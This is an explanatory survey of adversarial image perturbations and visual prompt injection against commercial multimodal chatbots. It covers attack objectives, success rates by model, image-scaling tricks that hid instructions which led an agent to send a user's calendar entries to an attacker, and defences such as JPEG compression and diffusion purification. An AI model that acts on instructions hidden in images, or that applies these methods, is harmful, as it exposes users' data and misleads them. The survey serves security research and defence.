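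The results for AnyAttack are harder to reconcile. Nie and colleagues found that it had almost stopped working, but Zhao and colleagues reported that it succeeded on 22% to 39% of 1,000 images against five even newer models. Zhao and colleagues count any similarity score above 0.3 as a success, but this cannot explain the whole gap. AnyAttack's average score on the ten models in the table was 0.062, so at most about a fifth of the scores can have exceeded 0.3. The two groups probably ran the attack differently.

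The two groups' results agree more closely for the stronger methods. Both found that M-Attack-V2 does much better than M-Attack, and that OpenAI's models resist it more than Anthropic's do. Each group was promoting its own attack and had less reason to get the best results from a rival's, so the success rates it reports for a rival's attack are more likely to be too low than too high.

### M-Attack-V2: averaging over several crops

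M-Attack-V2 is meant to correct the weakness that Zhao and colleagues found in M-Attack, which is that successive crops produce nearly unrelated gradients. With the target held fixed, the similarity between the gradients of two crops fell below 0.1 when the crops shared less than about 80% of their combined area.

M-Attack-V2 computes gradients for K crops at every step and follows their average. If σ² is the variance of the gradient from one crop, and ρ the average correlation between the deviations of different crops, then

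variance of the average ≤ σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρ · σ²

With ρ = 0.1, for example, ten crops reduce the variance to at most 19% of its original value, and a hundred crops reduce it to at most 11%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few crops. In practice, the similarity between gradients at successive steps rose from almost zero to about 0.2. M-Attack-V2 did better with 100 steps than M-Attack did with 500.

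Cropping the target picture also changes the attack's aim at every step. If the target shows a child with a cake, one crop may show mostly tablecloth. Zhao and colleagues therefore crop the target only slightly and search a photo collection for a few similar pictures to use as additional targets. The attack then works towards what these pictures have in common instead of the details of one crop.

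Removing both changes lowered success from 58% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna and from 68% to 49% on GPT-6 Astra. The attack also reuses gradients from earlier steps, but this made little difference on Astra.

### MPCAttack: surrogates with different training

Most attacks since M-Attack have used only CLIP encoders as surrogates, so a perturbation can exploit quirks of CLIP's training that other kinds of encoder do not share. MPCAttack, by Li, Xu and colleagues, adds two other kinds of surrogate, DINOv2 and InternVL3. DINOv2 was trained on images without captions and represents more visual detail than CLIP does. InternVL3 is a small multimodal language model whose encoder was trained together with its language model.

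MPCAttack joins the vectors from all three into one long vector and compares the attacked image with both the target and the original photograph. Let sₜ be its similarity to the target, sₒ its similarity to the original, and τ a constant that determines how strongly differences count. Leaving out a balancing factor, the attacker minimises

−log( exp(sₜ/τ) / (exp(sₜ/τ) + exp(sₒ/τ)) )

The fraction inside the logarithm is the target's share of the total. If τ is 0.1, the similarity to the target is 0.6 and the similarity to the original is 0.5, the target's share is 73%. If the similarity to the original drops to 0.3, the share rises to 95%, although the image is no more similar to the target. The attack thus rewards removing the original content, which M-Attack's objective does only indirectly.

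For targeted attacks, Li and colleagues reported success rates of 78.4% on GPT-4o, 88.0% on GPT-5, 78.9% on Gemini 2.0 and only 8.2% on Claude 3.5. They also tested an untargeted version, which only has to make the description differ from that of the original image, and it succeeded on 66.7% of images with Claude 3.5. So Claude 3.5 often described the altered photographs incorrectly, even though it rarely gave the description the attacker wanted.

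The choice of surrogates seems to matter as much as MPCAttack's way of combining them. When Zhao and colleagues added InternVL3 and DINOv2 to the four CLIP encoders of M-Attack-V2, the attack's success rate on three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 points. With the same surrogates as MPCAttack, M-Attack-V2 beat it by 24 to 32 points on those models.

### O-Attack: several late layers and agreement between surrogates

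O-Attack uses only CLIP encoders as surrogates. An encoder processes an image in a series of layers, and earlier attacks on chatbots mostly compared images only at the last one. O-Attack compares the attacked image with the target at several late layers and averages the similarities, because the layers just before the last can resemble those of other models at least as closely as the last one does. At each step it also switches off a small random part of each surrogate's internal signals, a technique called dropout. This makes the surrogates slightly different at every step, so the perturbation cannot rely on one particular pathway.

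The objective also penalises disagreement. If μ is the average similarity to the target over all surrogates and crops, and σ² the variance of these similarities, the attacker solves

maximise μ − λσ², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A second term of the same form compares the image with captions. It rewards similarity to a description of the target and subtracts similarity to a description of the original.

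Suppose one attacked image has similarities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.30 on three surrogates, and another has 0.70, 0.68 and 0.72. Both average 0.70, but the second has a far smaller variance, so O-Attack prefers it. Nie and colleagues justify this with a lower bound. If the unknown model behaves like a weighted mixture of the surrogates, the similarity there is at least

μ − √κ · σ

where κ grows as the weights become less equal. If the unknown model happens to resemble only the third surrogate, κ is 2. The bound is then 0.30 for the first image and 0.68 for the second. An attacker who cannot know which surrogate the target resembles is better off with the second image. Nothing guarantees that a commercial model behaves like such a mixture, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that similar encoders alone do not prove it.

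They also tested the parts of the method separately. The table gives average success rates over six commercial models.

| Version | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| M-Attack | 39.7% |
| Agreement objective only | 59.8% |
| With captions | 60.7% |
| With captions and late visual layers | 71.2% |
| Full O-Attack, including dropout | 81.4% |

The largest gain, 20 points, came before the attack used the late layers, which Nie and colleagues present as their main discovery. The agreement objective averages over several crops, as M-Attack-V2 does, and this may explain much of that gain. The last step in the table is also uncertain, because it may compare results from different numbers of images. The success rates behind the three intermediate versions are all whole percentages, which suggests 100 images, while those for M-Attack and the full method come from 1,000.

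O-Attack can work with few surrogates. With only one CLIP encoder it still averaged about 60%, compared with 46.2% for FOA-Attack with three.

### Beyond captions

O-Attack can also leave traces of the original picture in the description. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, the photograph showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water. Most models reported geese or ducks, but many placed them next to a brightly coloured dock or boat, evidently a trace of the fire engine. In another example, the photograph showed a motorboat and the target showed sheep in a field, and several models described sheep looking out of a red vehicle.

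Asking models about the original photograph tests more directly how much of its content they still recognize. Nie and colleagues attacked 300 photographs from VQA v2, a standard collection of images with questions and human answers. Six commercial models scored 60.7% on average on the unaltered photographs, 29.3% on those attacked with M-Attack and 16.1% on those attacked with O-Attack. The attacked images thus keep much of their effect even when the attacker does not know what the user will ask. However, the scores do not show whether the wrong answers were ones an attacker would have chosen.

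Making a model give a specific false answer is harder than making it give any false answer, as Hu and colleagues found in 2025 with text in images. Their later attack, Omni-Attack, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, targets open-ended questions. Nie and colleagues did not include it in their comparison of attacks.

### VISTA: using answers to find weak regions

Transfer attacks usually treat every part of an image alike or concentrate on the regions that matter most to the surrogate models, but the target model may rely on different regions. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* presents VISTA, which looks for those regions by querying a multimodal model. The attacker covers parts of the image one at a time and sends each version to the model with three kinds of question: one that asks for a neutral description, one that asks about the target object, and one that suggests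 the object is there.

The attacker then scores each region based on how much the neutral description changes when the region is covered, how readily the model reports the target object, how easily suggestion changes its answer, and how far that answer moves from the original scene towards the target. The first measure has the most weight. Regions with high scores receive stronger gradient updates and may change by up to the full perturbation budget, while other regions have a lower limit. The attacker still computes the perturbation on open surrogate models, because text answers do not provide gradients.

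VISTA can question either the target itself or an open model that stands in for it. In tests on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, its highest success rate was 97% when it questioned the target and 93% when it questioned an open model. Although these figures are not averages, they suggest that an open model provides most of the useful information, so an attacker may lose little by avoiding the target's logs.

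VISTA's noise is also fairly weak on average. The paper reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, so the root-mean-square change is at most about 8 of the 255 levels, half of what a budget of 16/255 allows.

### One perturbation for many photographs

All of these methods compute a new perturbation for every photograph. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to any photograph to make a model describe the same false scene. Someone who wanted to alter thousands of pictures, or pictures that do not exist yet, would have to do the expensive computation only once. With x for an ordinary photograph, f for a surrogate encoder and L for the distance between two vectors, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

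minimise average over x and f of L( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, explain why attacks designed for a single image work poorly on other images. Such attacks can build on what the original photograph already contains. In one example, FOA-Attack used the shadows in a picture to make a model detect a cat, but the same noise failed on another photograph without those shadows.

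TarVRoM-Attack involves more randomness than M-Attack because each step draws a random photograph as well as random crops of that photograph and the target. It therefore averages over several views of the target, including one centred on the region where the surrogate's attention is highest. Averaging over m independent views divides the gradient variance caused by the choice of view by m.

TarVRoM-Attack also changes how FOA-Attack matches image parts. In a universal attack, many parts of a given photograph have no suitable match in the target, and forcing a match only adds noise. TarVRoM-Attack therefore gives more weight to parts that already resemble something in the target. The October 2026 extension of FOA-Attack similarly relaxes the matching for single images.

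Lu and colleagues train a single starting pattern on many different targets. Taking 50 steps from this pattern towards a new target gave results comparable to or better than taking 300 steps from scratch. The attacker needs fewer than 20 example photographs for each new target.

On photographs not used to create the attack, Lu and colleagues improved on the best earlier universal method by 23.7 percentage points with GPT-4o and 19.9 with Gemini 2.0. OpenAI and Google have since replaced these models. The gains may not carry over to OpenAI's later models, because those proved harder to attack even with perturbations made for a single image.

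### GPT-6 and other models of autumn 2026

Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on the newest models in these studies. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, with a score above 0.3 counted as a success. The first four columns of figures use 100 pairs of photograph and target, and the last uses 1,000. "Extra surrogates" means that the attack also used InternVL3 and DINOv2.

| Target model | M-Attack | MPCAttack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, extra surrogates | M-Attack-V2, 1,000 pairs |
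|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 48% | 60% | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 38% | 61% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 49% | 76% | 83% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 98% | 97% | 99% | not tested |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 100% | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 100% | 95% | 99% | 88% |

OpenAI's models are again the hardest to attack, and the other three offer almost no resistance. Even M-Attack, by then more than a year old, made Claude Sonnet 5.5 describe something like the target in 85 of 100 cases. Evidently, a company's newer models are not always safer against this kind of attack than its older ones.

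In the 2025 tests, success rates at a threshold of 0.3 were far above the keyword rates, but in the newer tests the two measures are much closer. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra, the success rate is 60% and the keyword rate 50%; with 1,000 pairs, they are 53% and 47%. Zhao and colleagues had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, and the new judge may give high scores less readily. If so, the fall in M-Attack's success rate from 98% on GPT-5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra exaggerates the difference between the two models. The keyword rates of 65% and 34% are a safer comparison, though the same two judges also did the keyword matching.

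The results for 100 pairs also vary. Zhao and colleagues report a success rate of 76% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in one table and 58% in another, apparently with the same settings. On GPT-6 Astra, the two figures are 60% and 68%. Part of the variation may occur because the models do not always give the same answer to the same image. The figures from 1,000 pairs are more reliable, and none is higher than its counterpart in the main test on 100 pairs.

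Neither group reports results for O-Attack on a GPT-6 model. O-Attack would probably do better than M-Attack-V2 there too, because it has a large lead on GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 might have a weakness that GPT-6 does not.

### Smaller changes, visibility and cost

These success rates depend heavily on how much the attacker may change the image. Nie and colleagues tested three perturbation budgets on six commercial models:

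| Budget | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | MPCAttack | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 33.2% | 34.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 55.7% | 60.2% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 69.2% | 69.7% | 81.4% |

With a budget of 12/255, O-Attack does about as well as its strongest rivals do with 16/255. Reducing the budget from 16/255 to 8/255 lowered its success rate from 77.2% to 52% on GPT-5.4 and from 79.7% to 25% on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The rates for 12/255 and 8/255 are again whole percentages for each model, which would fit a test on 100 images. If so, each is uncertain by about ten points either way, which makes them much less precise than the rates for 16/255.

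Zhao and colleagues also tested M-Attack-V2 with a perturbation limit of 4/255. It succeeded in only 13% of cases on GPT-6 Astra and 20% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in 57% on Grok 4.7.

People can sometimes see a perturbation at the usual budget of 16/255. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to sort 25 altered and 25 unaltered pictures, participants recognised 42% of the images altered by M-Attack-V2 at this budget and 27% at 8/255. They rarely mistook an unaltered picture for an altered one. The participants knew to look for noise, so someone scrolling past a photograph would presumably notice it less often. In a separate test, participants picked out 84% of AnyAttack's images and about 30% of those made with either version of M-Attack. The newer attacks have become more effective, but they are less conspicuous than AnyAttack.

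Neither money nor hardware is much of an obstacle for an attacker who needs only a few images. O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, so 1,000 images would keep one card busy for just under three days. Using fewer crops at each step cuts the time to 86 seconds and lowers the average success rate on six models to 71.7%, still slightly above that of MPCAttack, which takes 79 seconds. Nie and colleagues measured 283 seconds for M-Attack-V2. Zhao and colleagues needed only 24 seconds for a version with fewer crops, processing many images together.

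### More reasoning before the answer

Many newer models can vary how much they reason before answering. More reasoning might help if a model used it to check its first impression of the image. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels, from no reasoning to the highest, and found that more reasoning did not reliably protect either model. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and 70% with high effort. In one case, the model resisted the attack when it answered directly but described the target after reasoning at length. Nie and colleagues do not state how many images they used for this test. If they used 100, the six-point difference could easily be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that reasoning makes the model more vulnerable.

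Zhao and colleagues found much the same on GPT-5. From low to high reasoning effort, M-Attack's success rate fell from 98% to 93%, FOA-Attack's rose from 94% to 96%, and M-Attack-V2's fell from 100% to 99%.

OpenAI's o3 could zoom in on parts of an image and examine them again as it reasoned, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded in 98% of cases. In one of them, o3 identified the centre of the picture as uncertain and enlarged it, but its final answer remained close to the target. Seed 2.0 Lite behaved similarly in some of Nie and colleagues' examples. It described one picture as distorted and glitched, but still reported the boats from the target.

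## Text placed in images, and what attackers have been seen to use

Multimodal models can read, so an attacker can mislead one by writing words into a picture. This is called visual prompt injection, and it needs no surrogate model, gradient or perturbation budget. It transfers to new models more easily than the jailbreak images of Schaeffer and colleagues did, because any model that reads English can recognise the same sentence. Because visual prompt injection is much easier, some security researchers doubt that real attackers would bother with pixel perturbations.

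### From a mislabelled apple to hidden instructions

In 2021, OpenAI described single units in its CLIP network that respond to a subject in whatever form it appears. One responded to a picture of a spider, the comic-book hero Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responded to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs. CLIP combines the responses of such units in a nearly linear way when it classifies a picture, so writing can outweigh everything else in the picture. Adding a few dollar signs to a picture of a poodle was enough to make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. The Decoder describes the best-known example, in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. OpenAI called these typographic attacks and pointed out that they require only pen and paper.

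CLIP only matches pictures to labels, so text in a picture could only change the label. An MLLM also contains a language model trained to follow instructions, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in a picture. Jain and colleagues call the resulting attack cross-modal prompt injection and attribute it to the model's instruction following. Of the 65 studies they tabulate, 14 are about controlling a model's behaviour and 20 are about causing errors.

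Attacks on GPT-4V using text in images appeared within weeks of its release. *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), part of a Chinese-language series on AI security, describes one from October 2023. Riley Goodside, known for testing language models, wrote white text on a white background, so the image looked blank to a person. The model read the text, followed its instructions and mentioned a shop's discount instead of describing the image. Researchers have since used barely visible text in the same way on cancer images.

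Training a model to ignore commands in pictures would not protect it from false labels, such as the note on the apple, which contained no command. The model still has to read signs, labels and menus because users ask about them, and it usually can't check whether a label is true.

### Text that appears only after shrinking

Anyone who raises the contrast can easily find white text on a white background. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a way to hide text better. Many services shrink large pictures before passing them to the model, and Trail of Bits made images whose text becomes legible only in the smaller version.

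Suppose a service shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so that each 4-by-4 block of pixels becomes one pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps one of the sixteen pixels and discards the rest. If fifteen pixels in a block have a brightness of 200 and one has a brightness of 40, the average is 190, so to a person looking at the whole picture the block hardly differs from a plain block of 200. But if the service keeps the dark pixel, the model receives 40. An attacker who knows which pixel is kept can choose its value in every block so that the kept pixels form a second picture inside the first.

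The change to that one pixel is 160 levels, ten times the usual perturbation budget. It escapes notice because it affects only a sixteenth of the pixels, spread evenly across the image. Trail of Bits explains the effect with the sampling theorem, which states how closely a pattern must be sampled to be reconstructed. When the samples are too far apart, several patterns fit them equally well, so an attacker can choose an image that shows one pattern at full resolution and another when sampled.

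Other methods blend pixels. A plain average of the sixteen would give the model 190, and the attack would fail. Bicubic interpolation, a common choice, also uses sixteen pixels but gives some much more weight than others. If the middle four have a weight of 0.2 each, the outer twelve share the remaining 0.2. With the middle four at 40 and the others at 200, the average brightness is 160, but the shrunken pixel is 72. The gap between the average and the shrunken pixel is smaller than before, and the attacker has to alter more pixels, so Trail of Bits used pictures with large dark areas, where the changes are harder to see.

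With S for the shrinking step, x for the visible picture and t for the hidden one, the problem is roughly

minimise ‖S(x + δ) − t‖²

This objective resembles those of the transfer attacks, but it is far easier to solve because it involves no unknown encoder. S is a fixed weighted sum from a public software library, and the attacker can compute the result before sending anything. The attacker does need to learn which method and library the service uses, because the same method behaves slightly differently in each library. Trail of Bits identified both by submitting test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, and examining the distortions in the images that came back.

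The attack worked on Google's Gemini through its website, API and command-line tool, and on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and another company's product, Genspark. In the most serious demonstration, a user gave the command-line tool a harmless-looking picture, and the model sent entries from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. This required a second weakness, because the tool was connected to an automation service that by default approved every action without asking the user. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture while the model received the small one, so even a careful user would not have seen the image the model received.

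Trail of Bits reports demonstrations but gives no success rates. The principle is not new, as SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* points out. Earlier researchers had used it against image classifiers that required a fixed input size. The hidden picture can now contain instructions, and the model may be able to act on them. Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, a free program that produces such images. Its abstract for Black Hat Europe, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the idea to audio and to other processing steps before the model. The company advises limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users exactly what the model receives.

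### InkJect and the measured success rates

On 1 July 2026, the AI security vendor DeepKeep (2026) announced a "new class" of vulnerability called InkJect. The attacker places an image containing concealed instructions in a public code repository, and a model reads the image when a developer asks it to build something using that repository as a reference. In DeepKeep's test, the developer wanted a simple information page for a website, but the model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker. DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible. Davison (2026) reports in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* that the company informed OpenAI and Anthropic.

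These are a vendor's claims about a problem that its own product is meant to solve. The announcement says that success rates varied between models but gives none of them, and even a model that followed the instructions in one image out of a hundred would count as susceptible. Goodside had already used one of the techniques it describes, white text on white, in 2023. DeepKeep's statement that this kind of attack has received almost no academic attention is hard to reconcile with the survey by Jain and colleagues, where 58 of the 65 tabulated studies involve images or video. DeepKeep's more useful finding is that text drawn at a slant or in perspective got past scanners that look for writing in images, while the models could still read it.

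Academic groups have published success rates. *Image-based Prompt Injection* reports success of up to 64% on everyday photographs with GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old. The method finds a suitable region of each photograph and sizes the lettering to fit. Ding, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on image captioning. By the looser of their two criteria, their attack succeeded on 81% of images with GPT-4o, 79% with Gemini 2.5, 56% with GPT-5 and 8% with Claude 4.5. By the stricter criterion, it succeeded on 74% with GPT-4o and 7% with the older Claude 3.5.

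Claude's low figures may not last, just as its early resistance to M-Attack did not. They are also compatible with DeepKeep's announcement, since an 8% success rate is enough for an attacker who can plant many images and needs only one to work.

### The argument that real attackers do something simpler

Long before these attacks, some of the people who had started research on adversarial examples were questioning its assumptions. One was Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced the fast gradient sign method and co-wrote *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). He and his colleagues looked at well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them. The attacker receives a random picture, may change it only within a small limit, and wins if the model gets it wrong. They then asked which real attackers are bound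 by those rules, and sorted possible attacks by what the attacker is free to do.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given picture, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| A given picture, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that deceives face recognition while guards are watching |
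| Anything that delivers a certain content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
| Anything at all | A fake face to unlock a stolen phone |

Pirates who stream boxing matches crop the picture or add a wide border, which viewers do not mind. Spammers make their images from scratch, so the images do not have to resemble an original. The usual example in the defence papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

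Gilmer and colleagues also objected to using the perturbation budget as a measure of visibility. Shifting a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is almost impossible to see, yet it changes many pixel values by more than any usual budget allows. They conceded that an attacker often benefits from a less noticeable change, because it is easier to deny and may go undetected for longer, but argued that such an attacker can fall back on a more visible change if the subtle one fails.

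Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from examples, but *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and companies, used data. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages, most of which differed from anything in its training data. They examined a smaller set by hand, 100 pages according to the paper's website, and found evasive tricks that had been known for decades.

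Their second case was Facebook's spam detection, which combines machine learning with other techniques in several layers. The first layers block attacks that need many attempts, and the system delays its verdict, so a spammer learns little from each try. The third was a 2021 competition in which teams had to get phishing pages past an unknown detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners were also the last to submit. Researchers usually count queries, which leaves out the time people spend thinking. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money.

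The phishing evidence comes only from 9,000 pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it excludes any page the detector confidently accepted. Optimised attacks could be among the excluded pages, because they often make a model confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits in 2014. The Facebook case also applies only in part, because it involves a hidden system with delayed answers. Many moderation filters may well work this way, but a public chatbot answers at once, and transfer attacks need hardly any queries. At the end of their presentation, Apruzzese and colleagues ask again whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer that they cannot prove it yet.

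### When a small perturbation would be worth the trouble

The argument about effort depends on how much effort an attack takes at the time. Apruzzese and colleagues found that half of the papers they reviewed came with public source code. Once a program exists, the attacker no longer has to understand the method, and computing an image takes minutes on a consumer graphics card. Anamorpher even has a graphical interface. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) replies to the slogan about real attackers that an attacker without gradients could also search for weaknesses at random, although its own results show that gradients are good at locating the places worth changing.

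Still, typing a sentence into a picture will always be easier than running an optimisation. As optimisation gets easier, more people can make perturbations, but they would choose them only where text would not work. One such case is a picture that a person sees before the model does. The user in the calendar demonstration looked at the image and decided to upload it, and visible instructions would presumably have stopped them. In the terms used by Gilmer and colleagues, this attacker needs a picture that looks genuine. It need not be indistinguishable from an original, because nobody compares the two. A perturbation budget of 16/255 fits that requirement quite well. People can sometimes see changes of that size, which would be a serious flaw in an attack that must never be noticed but may not matter for a picture on a website.

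Image scaling also hides an attack from human viewers, and it needs no surrogate model, so concealment from people is only part of the case for perturbations. Perturbations have two further advantages. They contain no writing for a text scanner to find, even after the service has shrunk the picture. They can also remove something from the description. Text can instruct a model to leave something out, but the model may refuse, and a filter without a language model cannot follow instructions.

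In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues show an attack that would be harder to notice than a false scene or a strange command. Their altered images make a model answer questions about the picture in a style, mood or political direction the attacker chooses. The answers still refer to what the picture contains, so a user who compares the two would find nothing wrong and have little reason to suspect the image. An attacker could try the same with hidden text, but would depend on the text staying hidden.

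### Confirmed misuse

Lists of attacks on real products can include tests by academics, so they can give a misleading impression of how common malicious attacks are. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) names Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla as companies whose production systems had faced adversarial attacks in the previous three years. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposed real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had tested a live product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to do the same. The experiments on Bard and GPT-4V are of this kind.

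By contrast, people have used hidden text in practice, and Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* collects the cases. In July 2025 journalists found scientific manuscripts with hidden requests for a favourable review, aimed at referees who had a chatbot do the reviewing. A later analysis counted 18 such manuscripts. Some of the scientists said they had only meant to catch these referees, but that would hardly require asking for a favourable review. In February 2026 Microsoft identified 31 companies that had hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons so that assistants would remember them. A study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in about 1%. In July 2026 a court in Connecticut sanctioned a plaintiff for filing a motion with tiny white text that asked any AI model to agree with it.

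All of these people had something ordinary to gain and used a technique that anyone with a word processor can manage, much as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted. However, they hid their text in documents and web pages, while researchers or security companies carried out all the attacks on images described above, from Goodside's blank picture to InkJect.

None of these records contains a confirmed malicious use of a pixel perturbation against a deployed MLLM. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still says there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients, but it concerns network intrusion and cites Apruzzese and colleagues instead of reporting a new search. They searched in 2022, before OpenAI and Google had released chatbots that accept images, so their search cannot show whether attackers have used gradients against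 such models.

Text hidden in a file is also more likely to be discovered than a perturbation in a photograph. Anyone who inspects the file can find the text and see what the attacker wanted. A perturbed photograph looks normal, and the only symptom is a wrong description, which models also produce without any attack. A victim would probably blame the model, and an incident database would at most record the error as a hallucination.

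## Defences and how they have held up

Researchers developed most defences against these attacks for image classifiers, before the chatbots they would now protect existed. Attackers who knew how the defences worked broke many of them on those classifiers. Few tests have used the attacks of 2025 and 2026, and most of these didn't adapt the attack to the defence, so their results apply to an attacker who doesn't know the defence is there. Longer reasoning and remedies for ordinary hallucination have not reliably helped, probably because neither corrects the encoder's mistake.

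### Resizing, noise and JPEG compression

The simplest defence alters the image slightly, for example by resizing or compressing it, before the encoder processes it. The content stays recognisable, but a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may not survive.

Resizing probably offers little protection against current attacks. M-Attack and its successors enlarge random crops of the image at every step, which favours perturbations that withstand resizing. Adding random noise should not help much either. In a linear model, the effects of the noise mostly cancel out, leaving nearly all of the attack's effect. In a deep network, noise may disrupt a fragile perturbation, but it does not tend to cancel one.

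JPEG compression is more selective. It removes much of a diffuse noise pattern but keeps larger shapes. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, and rounds the fine ones most coarsely because people hardly notice them. At quality 75, the standard brightness table rounds the even tone to a multiple of 8 and the finest pattern to a multiple of 50. If an attacker moves each pixel in a block up or down by 16 levels at random, the strength of each pattern changes by about 16, and in a smooth part of the picture most of the fine patterns round to zero. If the attacker instead brightens the whole block by 16 levels, the even tone changes by 128, which survives the rounding.

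Zhao and colleagues tested their attack, M-Attack-V2, against JPEG compression and against DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model. The table shows how often the attack still succeeded, counting a similarity score above 0.3 as a success.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| DiffPure, 25 steps | 72% | 20% | 56% |
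| DiffPure, 75 steps | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression made a clear difference only on Gemini. The original M-Attack, whose perturbations contain fragments of the target picture, also survived compression. It succeeded on 91% of images with GPT-4o, compared with 95% without compression in the 2025 tests. AnyAttack, whose perturbations look more like diffuse noise, succeeded on only 5% after compression, compared with 42% in the 2025 tests. This comparison is rough because AnyAttack may have been run differently in the two sets of tests, but the drop is consistent with how JPEG works.

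An attacker who knows that a service compresses images can compress the picture at every step of the attack as well. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker computes the loss on the compressed picture and then treats the compression as if it had changed nothing. With J for the compression, f for the model and L for the loss, the approximation is

∇_δ L( f(J(x + δ)) ) ≈ ∇_z L( f(z) ), evaluated at z = J(x + δ)

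If the defence changes the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random changes, much as M-Attack-V2 averages over crops.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the first technique in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* and used both to defeat published defences based on compression, cropping and random resizing. They had access to the classifier's weights, but an outsider can use the same techniques on surrogates.

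### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to remove noise from pictures step by step. DiffPure, introduced in 2022, uses such a model as a filter. It first adds random noise η to the incoming image, which may contain a perturbation:

xₜ = √aₜ · (x + δ) + √(1 − aₜ) · η

Here aₜ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. In a common schedule of 1,000 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of about 12 brightness levels after 25 steps and about 31 after 75. A perturbation of at most 16 levels is comparable to the noise after 25 steps but well below the noise after 75, which probably explains why 75 steps worked so much better in Zhao and colleagues' test.

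The drawback is that the diffusion model fills in whatever the noise has covered with something plausible, which may not match the original. Small print and faint detail are probably most at risk. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that 75 steps come close to generating the image from scratch. They report no results for unaltered photographs, so their test does not show how much the defence would degrade them.

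Their measure also favours the defence. An attack counts as a success only if the description resembles the target picture, so a filter that turned every image grey would reduce the rate to almost zero. With a success rate of 7%, the attacker rarely got the chosen description, but the model may still have described the original image incorrectly in the other 93%.

Promptfoo's *Enhanced LVLM Encoder Transfer*, an entry in the software company's catalogue of AI vulnerabilities, calls DiffPure the most effective defence against SGMA, an attack whose developers tested it on GPT-5.4. The entry gives no success rates with the defence in place and notes that no independent reproduction is documented. It attributes the finding to Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, whose main experiments measure the attack, there called GDA, without any defence.

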